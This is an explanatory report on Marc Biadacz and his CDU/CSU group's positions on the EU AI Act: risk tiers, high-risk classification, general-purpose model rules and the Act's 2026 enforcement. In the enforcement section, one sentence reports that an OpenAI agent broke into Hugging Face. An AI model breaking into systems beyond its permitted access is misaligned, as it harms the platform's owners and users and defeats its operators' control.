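# Marc Biadacz's positions on the EU AI Act and risk-based regulation

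## Marc Biadacz and his own record on the AI Act

Marc Biadacz (born 1979) is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). Since October 2017 he has represented Böblingen, a district near Stuttgart, in the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. He works mainly on labour and social policy. An undated job-board profile, politjobs' *Office of Parliamentary member Marc Biadacz, MdB*, lists his former post as "chairman" of the CDU/CSU group in the Committee on Labour and Social Affairs. "Chairman" must mean the group's lead member on the committee, since Friedrich Merz chaired the CDU/CSU group itself, which is the joint parliamentary group of the two Christian Democratic parties.

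Biadacz also had a seat on the Committee on Digital Affairs while the EU was negotiating its law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. His party was then in opposition to the Ampel government, the coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) that took office in December 2021. The committee's records contain very little about his views on the Act. He asked no questions at either of its public hearings on the law, and he did not speak in the plenary debate of 13 October 2023. The record from those years otherwise consists of texts that his parliamentary group issued collectively and some facts about which committees he sat on.

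### The law in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is mostly product law: it sets conditions for putting AI systems on the European market and using them there. Kilian Groß, who headed the European Commission's AI policy unit, called it "strictly risk-based" before the digital committee in May 2024, meaning that regulation should never go further than the risk. His remarks are in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), the verbatim transcript. The law sorts uses of AI into four levels:

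- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans these uses. An example is social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score.
- High risk. Companies may sell and use these systems, but only under strict duties. Software that ranks job applicants belongs here.
- Limited risk. The duty is openness: people who chat with a bot must be able to know that it is one.
- Minimal risk. A spam filter, for instance, gets almost no new obligations.

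Most of the debate has been about the second level. A system can fall into it as part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and education. Its provider must then show before the sale that it meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. In the committee's first hearing, on 26 September 2022, Catelijne Muller of the organisation ALLAI reminded members that high-risk AI remains legal but has to meet higher standards. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022) also records a disagreement about how much AI the category would cover. Joachim Bühler of the TÜV association, whose members test products, cited estimates of 5 to 15 percent. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI who was standing in for the industry association KI Bundesverband, guessed that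 it would be closer to 100 percent, because even a Google search could in theory cause someone psychological harm.

Neither figure is very reliable. Bühler did not say whose estimates he was using, and Glauner's example fits poorly with a law based on listed products and purposes, since web search as such is not on the list. Still, opponents were not the only ones who complained about unclear boundaries. Michael Backes, the head of the CISPA research centre for information security, thought the regulation could be an important step towards legal certainty, but he also found the draft too broad in places. He said that, for start-ups, he would most like to know what does *not* fall into the strict category.

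General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, are hard to fit into a scheme of this kind because one model can serve many purposes, and the Act has separate rules for them. Glauner pointed out in 2024 that the first draft did not cover large language models; the negotiators added them later. Supervision is divided the same way, with an AI Office inside the Commission overseeing the large models and national authorities dealing mainly with the systems that companies build and use.

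The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, fixed its position on 6 December 2022, as the CDU/CSU group noted in its July 2023 motion (Bundestag, *Europäische KI-Verordnung*, 2023). The European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. In its press release on that vote, the KI Bundesverband (2023) accepted strict requirements for uses such as critical infrastructure, but warned that the high-risk category now included AI that poses little or no risk to society. Parliament, Council and Commission agreed on a deal in December 2023 in the trilogue, their closing negotiation. Parliament adopted the text in March 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the German government's implementing bill (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

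The committee's chair, Tabea Rößner of the Greens, said in May 2024 that the bans would apply six months after the Act entered into force, the duties for general-purpose AI after one year, and most of the other rules after two. Some high-risk systems in already regulated products would have three years.

### Two hearings, four slots, one speaker

Biadacz was a full member of the digital committee at both hearings, in September 2022 and May 2024. The names at the front of the transcripts are a list of the committee's members, so they do not show that he attended.

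His silence there means less than it might seem to, because Ronja Kemmer, the CDU/CSU's rapporteur on artificial intelligence, took all four of the group's question slots. Each hearing had two rounds of questions, and each parliamentary group had five minutes per round, including the experts' answers. The CDU/CSU had the same nine full committee members on both dates, and the eight besides Kemmer asked nothing at either hearing. The SPD had ten, and two of them, Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn, asked all of its questions at both hearings. German parliamentary groups assign each file to a particular member, and Kemmer had the AI Act.

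Kemmer asked her questions for herself, or at most for her group, so they cannot be attributed to Biadacz. In 2022 she named the definition of AI and the high-risk class as the regulation's two sticking points. She asked Glauner how broad that class could sensibly be and who should do the checking beforehand, and asked Backes about research, test environments and the effect on start-ups and smaller firms. In 2024, when the law was nearly final, she remarked that the planned supervisory structure still made people who had worked on the subject for years dizzy. She then asked about conformity assessment, the choice of a market authority and where the staff would come from.

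A labour politician might well have wanted to speak about AI in the workplace, the subject on which Oliver Suchy of the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) gave evidence at both hearings. In 2022 Suchy supported the Act in general, but he saw no point in a high-risk category whose providers mostly certify themselves, and he thought the draft covered employment with too many restrictions. He also wanted the definition of AI to stay wide enough to include algorithmic management, which is software that takes part in decisions about staff. He praised the Ampel government for proposing an opening clause that would let member states make their own rules for AI at work.

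The clause made it into the law. At the second hearing, Suchy cited it as Article 2(11) and read it as a call for the German legislature to act. He wanted companies to be required to assess an AI system's effects on their workforce before introducing it, works councils to have a say early in the process, and a separate law on employee data protection. Groß confirmed for the Commission that member states may set stricter rules for employers' use of AI. So in May 2024 Germany had to decide whether to go beyond the Act to protect employees or stay at the European minimum, a question within Biadacz's field. Zorn used the SPD's time to ask Suchy for concrete proposals. The CDU/CSU spent its ten minutes on other subjects, and the Bundestag transcript does not show where Biadacz or his group stood on the question.

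### The plenary and the committee in autumn 2023

The Bundestag debated the CDU/CSU motion on the AI Act on 13 October 2023, together with one from the far-right AfD. After nearly 70 minutes it sent both to committee, according to its own report of the debate, *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). Biadacz spoke in the plenary that day, but on migration and social benefits. The Bundestag referred the motions without voting on their content, so there is no vote from that day that shows his position on the AI demands.

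The motion reached the digital committee on 15 November 2023. The agenda in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) lists the digital committee as the lead, with the committees for economic affairs, for education and research, and for EU affairs advising. It does not list the labour committee, where Biadacz held his strongest position in parliament, so his only official contact with his group's main text on the Act was through his seat on the digital committee.

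The next item on the same agenda was a government report on the labour ministry's think tank on digital work, the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft. Of the committee's meetings on the Act, this one is probably the most likely to include a remark by him on AI, but the agenda doesn't show who spoke. Outside the committee, the obvious places to look for a statement are his plenary speeches on work, his website and his replies on abgeordnetenwatch, a portal where citizens put questions to members of parliament. The hearings don't show what he may have said there.

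### Work on AI before there was an Act

Biadacz's involvement with AI policy predates the AI Act. He belonged to the Bundestag's Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a study commission of members and outside experts that finished its work in 2020. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* lists him in project group 4, on AI and work, education and research, which the SPD member René Röspel chaired. His place in that group is the clearest sign that he came to AI through labour market issues.

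In the Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), dated 7 September, the project group's members argued that rules should concentrate on essential framework conditions because AI develops too quickly and serves too many different purposes. They also noted that only 6 percent of German companies were using AI in 2020.

This is weak evidence of early scepticism about the AI Act. The Commission's proposal was still seven months away, and the preference for a framework over detailed rules is vague enough that both supporters and critics of the risk-based approach could have signed it. Biadacz also shared responsibility for the text with members of several parties and experts who belonged to none, so it shows what he worked on but not necessarily what he thought.

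### What a group motion shows about one member

The CDU/CSU motion is signed "Friedrich Merz, Alexander Dobrindt und Fraktion" ("and parliamentary group"). Merz led the group, and Dobrindt led its Bavarian CSU members. The Bundestag's rules allow a group to table a motion as a body, so the two leaders could sign for nearly 200 members, including Biadacz.

This means he belonged to a group that officially held the position. He would presumably have voted for it, because members of German parliamentary groups nearly always vote together, but for the same reason his vote would be weak evidence of his personal conviction. The signature line doesn't show who drafted the text or who argued against a paragraph in the group meeting, and a member who works mainly on pensions and job centres may have had no firm view on the definition of a high-risk system.

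The same caution applies to a text much closer to his own work. The CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag put written questions to the government under the title *Künstliche Intelligenz und die Zukunft der Arbeit* ("Artificial intelligence and the future of work"). In the preamble, the group wrote that experts agree AI will bring lasting change to work, employment and the welfare state, and that policymakers should prepare for this now. Biadacz probably had a hand in the text, given his role on the labour committee, but this is a guess, and the heading names only the group as author.

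A speech by Biadacz or a written answer to a constituent would be the best evidence of his own position on the AI Act. His signature on one of the letters that CDU/CSU members sent to Volker Wissing, the FDP digital minister, would also be better evidence than the motion, because members choose individually whether to sign such letters. It is unclear whether he signed one. Until such evidence turns up, it is accurate to write that the CDU/CSU group made demands about the AI Act, but not that Biadacz did.

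## What the CDU/CSU group wanted from the risk-based approach

The CDU/CSU group accepted that the EU should regulate AI according to risk, but argued about where to draw the lines between risk levels. In 2023 it even warned that the European Parliament was undermining the law's "risk-based basic logic". The group set out its demands in two Bundestag motions, one dated 27 September 2022 and written for the Council's negotiations, and the other dated 4 July 2023 and written for the trilogue. Neither motion shows what Biadacz himself thought.

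Several of the demands match the law that the EU adopted in 2024, but this is not evidence that the group brought those provisions about. It was an opposition group in one national parliament, and in 2022 it often backed proposals that the Czech government, then chairing the Council, had already made.

### What counts as AI

The definition of AI in the Commission's 2021 draft included statistical and optimisation methods. Patrick Glauner told the digital committee on 26 September 2022 that anyone who averages two numbers is using a statistical method, so every pocket calculator would count as AI under the draft. Michael Backes, who otherwise viewed the law more favourably, agreed that the definition covered a large part of all software, perhaps most of it.

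The group's first motion followed a day later. In it the group asked the government to keep conventional software out of the law and to ensure that new rules did not retroactively cover large numbers of existing applications. In 2023 the group went further and wanted the core of the definition of AI to be machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. The Council's and Parliament's definitions both still included logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which software reasons from rules and facts that people have entered. The second motion is not quite consistent on this, because the group also praised Parliament in it for making clear that simple software fell outside the law.

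Glauner himself doubted that the term "machine learning" would settle the matter. According to the Bundestag transcript, he said that the latest Council text already used the term without defining it, and that machine learning overlaps heavily with signal processing, which none of his colleagues had ever thought of regulating.

Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies how algorithmic systems affect people, opposed a narrow definition in principle. She said that a system's risks do not depend on how complex its technology is, and gave the example of SyRI, a technically very simple Dutch government system that a court had stopped on human rights grounds. She also thought that a narrow definition would reward companies for avoiding more advanced methods, which would hardly help innovation. Oliver Suchy of the DGB, who wanted the definition to include algorithmic management,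 wondered how the Council's proposed "certain level of autonomy" could be defined with legal certainty.

Müller's argument seems stronger on substance, though Glauner had a fair point about the drafting. But their dispute mattered less than the calculator example suggests, because a calculator that counts as AI has almost no new duties unless someone uses it for a purpose on the high-risk list. Joachim Bühler of the TÜV association told the committee that one could discuss definitions, but that the real issue was the high-risk category.

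Under the adopted Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a calculator, is therefore not covered. Logic- and knowledge-based systems can still be covered, which the group had wanted to prevent. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it gave expert and knowledge-based systems their own code in a new list of system types for testing bodies.

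### A second test for listed uses

The group's most far-reaching demand in 2022 was that a system should not count as high-risk merely because its purpose was listed in Annex III. It wanted both the severity and the likelihood of possible harm to be considered in every case. The group also supported a Czech proposal to add a further check to Article 6, which covers classification. The check would cover how much the system's output matters to a decision, how immediately the decision takes effect and whether a person can review it.

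The SPD rejected this on the day of the hearing. Parsa Marvi said in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022) that the Czech text would create a loophole for providers of risky AI and that the German government was right to draw a red line. Suchy also advised against examining uses case by case. Bühler wanted the EU to apply the strict rules to everything it had classed as high-risk, because companies and consumers need clarity. He compared companies that assess their own products to schoolchildren who mark their own dictations. His association's members would carry out many of the independent tests he recommended.

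Some testimony supported the group's premise. Müller said it is hardly possible to fix a system's risk categorically in advance. Jürgen Geuter of the design company ART+COM gave the example of a face-detection component, which is harmless when it helps a camera focus but which someone else can build into a very different system. Both wanted the risk assessed in the setting where the system is used, and neither concluded that fewer systems should face scrutiny.

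The group got most of what it asked for on this point. The adopted Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people by using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

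The SPD's worry was reasonable, since the provider decides whether its own system qualifies. But the provider has to document its reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The SPD had less success with its demand for independent assessment of high-risk systems. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor.

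### The environment as a criterion

By July 2023 the group also wanted to remove harm to the environment, which Parliament had added, from the criteria for high risk in Article 6(2), leaving health, safety and fundamental rights. It argued that otherwise almost every AI application could end up in the high-risk class.

The group's claim seems exaggerated. Article 6(2) classifies systems on the Annex III list, so an additional criterion there could bring more of the listed systems under the strict rules, but not a spam filter or a translation program. The group could more easily have defended the narrower claim that a loosely worded environmental test might leave very few listed systems exempt, since all AI uses electricity.

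Similar warnings were common in the industry. On the day of Parliament's vote, the digital industry association Bitkom called the risk-based approach good and right, but said it would become absurd if nearly every second application counted as high-risk. Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, also argued in *EU-Parlament entscheidet heute über den AI Act* (2023) that sustainability did not belong at the centre of the law. Bühler had estimated 5 to 15 percent for the Commission's draft, and neither Bitkom nor the group explained how they had arrived at their much higher figures.

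Geuter had argued the opposite at the hearing. He said that training large systems takes a lot of energy and that legislators should require an assessment of such side effects for every technology, not just AI. The group had wanted no environmental criterion in the test for high risk, and the adopted Act's test contains none.

### Schools and job advertisements

The group asked for narrower entries in Annex III in two areas. In education, it asked in both motions that the strict rules cover only AI that helps decide who gets into an educational institution, and not software that merely supports learning. The adopted list also includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. A maths program that marks pupils' answers to choose their next exercises would not have been high-risk under the group's proposal,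 but it probably is under the Act if a school uses it for that purpose.

The other area was recruitment, which is close to Biadacz's work on labour policy. In 2022 the group asked only that the rules not stifle innovative methods. In 2023 it wanted to delete the entry on targeted job advertisements, which it described as a tightening, although the Commission's 2021 draft had already included software for advertising vacancies. The group argued that employers needed room for selection methods that focus more on current skills, particularly when they recruit abroad.

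Suppose a company wants to hire electricians and buys a tool that selects which social network users see its job advertisement. The tool uses their age, location and browsing history to predict who is likely to apply.

Under Parliament's text, as the group described it, this tool was on the Annex III list and would be high-risk if it posed a significant risk. It might well have done, because a tool trained on past applicants could learn to show the advertisement mostly to young men, and women who never saw the vacancy could not apply or complain. The provider would then have had to meet the high-risk requirements before selling the tool.

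The group's demand would have taken the tool off the high-risk list. Data protection and anti-discrimination law would still have applied, but no one would have had to check the tool under the AI Act before it went on sale. Software that filters job applications would have remained high-risk, because the group asked to delete only the part about advertisements.

The adopted Act classifies the tool as high-risk, so the group got none of what it demanded on this point. Annex III expressly includes placing targeted job advertisements, and the provider cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3) because the tool profiles individuals.

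Several experts had already explained why they wanted strict rules for AI in employment. Bühler asked who would want to suffer discrimination in a job application because of their sex. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI said that AI in hiring, promotion and dismissal could undermine protections that employees had won over many years. Neither specifically discussed job advertising. Employers can exclude people through advertising as well as by rejecting their applications. Exclusion through advertising is arguably less serious, but it is harder to notice.

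### Sector rules and double regulation

The group objected to double regulation because the AI Act would repeat duties that other laws already impose. Medical device makers, for example, already have to manage risks under EU device rules. In 2023 the group named nine areas of EU law whose relationship to the Act was still unclear, from data protection to platform work. It praised Parliament for moving towards general principles that would apply differently in each sector, and asked the government to push this further. It wanted existing sector rules and technical standards to serve as the basis wherever possible.

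Glauner wanted to go much further than the group. He told the committee that cars, aircraft and nuclear plants already have their own safety laws, so the EU should sharpen those where AI raises new questions. He was not worried by the prospect of 27 different national AI laws, which he saw as healthy competition, whereas the group asked for uniform interpretation and enforcement in all member states.

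Relying on sector law carries its gaps over into AI regulation. Bühler pointed out that under the Commission's draft, the AI in a lift would be inspected because the lift already needed an independent inspection, but the AI in a toy that needed no inspection would not be, even if the AI was what made the toy dangerous. He mentioned Cayla, a talking doll with speech recognition. Many uses in Annex III, including recruitment, also have no product safety law to rely on.

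The 2024 Act remained a general law with some concessions to the sectors. Manufacturers could include the AI checks in the risk and quality management they already carried out. The EU left the requirements for vehicles and aircraft almost entirely to sector legislation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, then moved closer to the group's position. It allows the Commission to limit particular duties where product law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and duties this concerns.

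### The fundamental rights assessment

Parliament had also proposed a new Article 29a, which would have required an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The group wanted to delete it because, in its view, the Act already dealt with fundamental rights sufficiently and the new article was far more detailed than existing standards in the field. If the article stayed, the group wanted at least to drop a public consultation with a six-week reply period and to align the assessment with the one data protection law requires.

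The hearing took place nine months before Parliament adopted this text, so the experts could only discuss the general idea. Müller wanted public authorities to assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before and during its use. She said the draft placed most duties on developers, although much of the harm depends on who uses a system and for what. As an example of harm, Muller cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a system had wrongly marked tens of thousands of people as potential fraudsters. Suchy wanted impact assessments in the workplace too, but warned that only large companies with their own data scientists could easily carry them out. Others would depend on good documentation from the provider.

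This testimony weakens the group's main argument. A developer can consider fundamental rights in general, but cannot know how a particular benefits office will use the results. The objection to duplicate paperwork was stronger, because an authority that processes personal data may have to write a very similar assessment anyway.

The adopted Act kept the assessment as Article 27 but limited it mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It also dropped the six-week consultation. A public employment agency with the job advertisement tool would need to do the assessment, but an ordinary company would not. Since the 2026 changes, users of AI systems can refer to their data protection assessment or copy the relevant parts from it, which is close to the group's fallback demand.

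### The high-risk rules since July 2026

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed the omnibus in 2025, Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. It moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

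The official reason was that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

The delay could exempt the job advertisement tool from the high-risk duties. They will not apply if the provider puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

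The omnibus also narrowed the high-risk class for products. AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". The European Union has now clarified that software used only for convenience, quality control or better performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

Friedrich Merz, who had signed both motions and was now chancellor, asked for more than this while the EU was still negotiating. Opening the Hannover trade fair in April 2026, he promised to work for lighter AI rules and, if possible, to free industrial AI from what he called the EU's overly tight "corset". In *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*, published in the left-wing daily *Junge Welt*, Edinger (2026) objected that a blanket exemption would remove most of the protection where AI is a safety component in a machine, including the requirements for training data and human oversight.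 Industry was also pressing for changes. Siemens chief Roland Busch threatened to direct most of a planned billion euros of AI investment to the United States and China if the Act stayed as it was.

The group's 2023 motion had asked for sector-specific interpretation of the Act. Merz went further by calling for a whole branch of the economy to be removed from it. The final omnibus partly met his demand by moving machinery to the group of products that sector law governs, so the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to machinery directly. But the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Other industrial products, such as lifts, stay under the Act.

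The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only gained time. That is a fair description for Annex III, which still lists targeted job advertisements and the education entries. It is less convincing for machinery, where manufacturers will have to follow a different law, although how much easier that will be for them depends on requirements the Commission has not yet written.

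## What the group wanted for general-purpose AI models

In July 2023 the CDU/CSU group proposed that the AI Act require only the largest developers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, and that smaller developers have almost no duties. The EU adopted lighter rules for smaller models, but most of their developers must still provide documentation, and the law includes the copyright duties that the group wanted to delete. No comment by Biadacz on these models is known.

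### A late addition to the law

The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which most people in 2023 called "foundation models".

The subject barely came up at the digital committee's hearing in September 2022. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI said in her opening statement that she hoped to be asked about it, but nobody asked. Patrick Glauner raised it near the end, in an answer about liability. He cited a warning by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that the latest changes to the draft could make open-source developers liable. Glauner said that if his students put a simple statistical model online and a stranger did something terrible with it, the students would be held responsible.

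In December 2022, according to the group's motion, the governments in the Council agreed to keep generative AI largely out of the Act and to have the Commission first carry out an impact assessment and a consultation. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the week before. It reached 100 million users faster than any earlier application, and the G7 countries soon put generative AI at the top of their agenda. In June 2023 the European Parliament added rules for foundation models to its version of the law as Article 28b. Developers would have had to document their models, reduce foreseeable risks, inform companies building on the models, and disclose the copyrighted material used in training.

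### The fear of depending on foreign suppliers

The group believed that foundation models had more potential for innovation than any other kind of AI. It was therefore worried that about 73 percent of them came from the United States and 15 percent from China. In the Bundestag motion, the group said that Europe must not become completely dependent on foreign suppliers and merely buy their models.

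The two percentages come from a 2023 feasibility study for LEAM, a German initiative to develop large AI models in Europe. In the same motion, the group asked the government to support LEAM, so the study was partly an argument for a project that needed backing. Still, few people would have disputed the American lead. The figures are weaker evidence about regulation. Strict rules could make it harder for Europe to catch up, but they didn't cause the gap, which opened before any EU AI law was in force.

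### The four demands

The group made four demands about foundation models:

- Only very large developers should have the documentation duties in Article 28b. The EU should name these developers in a list based on clear criteria, as it does under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms.
- Developers below that threshold should only have to follow the AI Act's rules for systems that are not high-risk.
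- The Act should contain no copyright duties for foundation models.
- The EU should keep the rules adaptable to new technology and review the Act soon.

It also wanted a sharper distinction between "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI system", because it found Parliament's two definitions too similar.

Under the DSA, the Commission designates services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and these services have extra duties. It designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). The group did not say what the criterion for AI developers should be, although user numbers, revenue and computing power would each have produced a different list.

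### A small developer and a large one

Under the group's proposal, a large American company with a model used by hundreds of millions of people, for example, would presumably be on the list and would have to document its model. A start-up in Dresden with 40 employees that trains a language model for insurers would not, and would have little to do beyond making sure people know when they are dealing with AI.

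Suppose a software firm buys the start-up's model and turns it into a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is high-risk, so the firm has to document how it works and how well it performs. But the firm didn't train the underlying model and knows little about it. It would have to negotiate with the start-up for information that the law would have required the American model's developer to have documented.

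The group said it wanted companies that buy these models to be able to meet their own duties under the Act. Its threshold would have ensured this only for customers of the largest developers. Contrary to the group's aims, it might also have pushed cautious customers towards American models.

At the 2022 hearing, Jonas Andrulis had argued for sparing small developers. The rules would affect his own products, since he headed Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that developed large language models. According to the Bundestag transcript, he thought that many of the proposed rules had been written with the technology giants in mind. He said that a company like Amazon Web Services could easily hire teams to handle requirements and documentation, and that established companies could use complex regulation as a defence against younger competitors. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP asked him whether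 the draft made his company more or less competitive. Andrulis said that it made the company less competitive for the time being, and that comparable companies in the United States and China did not face these hurdles. Muller had told the committee that American and Chinese companies would have to follow the same rules to sell in the EU.

Andrulis was probably right about costs, since a small company has less revenue to spread them over. But he also said that special rules for start-ups were of limited help, because his customers and partners had to comply with the whole regulation and passed the requirements on to him. If so, the start-up in Dresden would still have to write much of the documentation, perhaps in a different form for each customer, and a single legal standard could be cheaper.

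Andrulis himself wanted the law to ban a short list of uses, permit everything else, and hold the people who use a method responsible for its effects. That would suit a bank with its own data scientists better than a small firm, which can't easily examine a model someone else built.

### Copyright

The group called the copyright duties double regulation because the EU already had a Copyright Directive. Germany applies part of that directive through section 44b of its Copyright Act, which allows developers to copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has objected. A newspaper publisher could therefore already refuse to let developers train on its articles, but it usually couldn't find out whether they had respected the refusal, because few developers disclosed their training data.

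A disclosure duty fills that gap, so "double regulation" doesn't describe it well. The EU could have put the duty in the Copyright Directive, as the group preferred, but that would have required a separate legislative procedure.

The Ampel government was more open to disclosure. In October 2023 it told the AfD in a written answer, *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*, that it welcomed transparency about training data in principle, provided that this was technically feasible and reasonable for developers and that legitimate secrets stayed protected.

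### The French, German and Italian paper

In autumn 2023 the Spanish government, which chaired the Council, was negotiating a tiered approach with stricter requirements for more powerful models. Germany, France and Italy resisted. On 18 November they circulated a joint paper opposing any statutory rules on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They wanted a code of conduct instead, under which developers would publish data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. Sanctions would be possible only after repeated breaches. They argued that the risks come from how AI is used, not from the technology itself.

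The paper brought the Ampel government closer to the opposition in one respect, since both now wanted lighter rules than Parliament did. The government wanted lighter rules for large developers than the group, which had accepted statutory documentation duties for them, but stricter rules for small ones. The code was meant for large and small providers alike, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* noted. The governments feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if the rules did not apply to them, which is also a good objection to the group's threshold.

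There is no sign that the group's motion caused the shift. In *AI Act at risk* (2023), the law firm Taylor Wessing called it a U-turn and attributed it to pressure from AI companies in the three countries. Aleph Alpha and the French company Mistral were the best-known developers among them. "U-turn" is a little strong for Germany. In its October answer, the German government had already said that regulation should focus mainly on applications, because the risks materialise there. But it had also asked for predictable, proportionate and achievable requirements for general-purpose AI, so at that point it still expected the law to contain some.

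The paper met strong criticism. In a letter on 28 November, AI experts warned the German government that the Act could become a historic failure if it left out foundation models. The Commission proposed a compromise that weakened the rules but kept the tiers, and the negotiators agreed on binding rules in December.

### What the Act requires

Chapter V of the adopted Act contains the rules for general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research, the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and these models according to their capabilities. The main measure of capability is the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

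The Commission's guidelines set the lower threshold at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of models above this threshold must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are largely exempt from the first two duties. Chapter V does not affect Glauner's students, because a simple statistical model needs only a tiny fraction of 10²³ FLOP.

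The upper threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower one. The Act presumes that models above it pose a systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Their developers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can designate other models as posing a systemic risk, and must publish a list of such models.

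The group got a list and a threshold, but the threshold works differently from the one it wanted. The start-up in Dresden has the four basic duties if its model is above the lower mark, and the software firm that buys the model is entitled to the information it needs. Company size also matters less than the group wanted. If the start-up raised enough money to train a model above the upper mark, it would have the same additional duties as the American company.

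The group got nothing it wanted on copyright. The Act expects developers to respect European opt-outs even when they train their models outside the EU. This arguably helps European developers, who have to follow EU copyright law when they train at home. The public summary of training data is less detailed than rights holders might wish. It covers the main data collections and explains other sources, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

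The group got more of what it wanted on adaptability, because the Commission can change the computing thresholds without a new law. The AI Act also includes a weaker version of the code that the three governments proposed. Developers have to comply with the law, but they can choose whether to show this by signing a code of practice or in another way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents and access to models, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. This maximum is harsher for small companies relative to their size. A developer with €10 million in turnover could in theory be fined more than it takes in each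 year, while a company with €100 billion could be fined at most 3 percent of its turnover, though the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

In its motion, the group had warned against large new authorities in Brussels. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). This is a small team to oversee the world's largest AI companies, and it started work a few days after news that an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

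The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The software firm in the example could use this channel if the start-up withheld information.

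Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright. These companies had either not published the training-data summary or not answered earlier informal questions. Until then, many developers had provided only sketchy information about their data, and some had provided none. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

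## The opposition's case against the Ampel government's negotiating line

The CDU/CSU group accused the Ampel government of weakening Germany in the AI Act negotiations through infighting. The government's own answers partly support this, as it had split responsibility between ministries and had no agreed position to report on many points during the negotiations. There is much less evidence that this reduced Germany's influence in Brussels. The accusation came from the group and its speakers, who did not include Biadacz.

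### Three ministries

In its July 2023 motion, the group wrote that the justice and economy ministries officially shared the lead on the Act, while the digital ministry was supposed to negotiate in Brussels. According to the Bundestag text, this showed a dispute among all three governing parties that greatly reduced Germany's influence.

The CDU/CSU-Fraktion opened its *Vorhaben der Bundesregierung bei der Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2022), a list of 38 written questions, by asking which ministry was responsible. The Bundesregierung (2022), the federal government, replied that the economy and justice ministries jointly led the negotiations under a decree the chancellor had issued on 8 December 2021. The digital ministry presented the agreed German position at Council meetings of telecommunications ministers.

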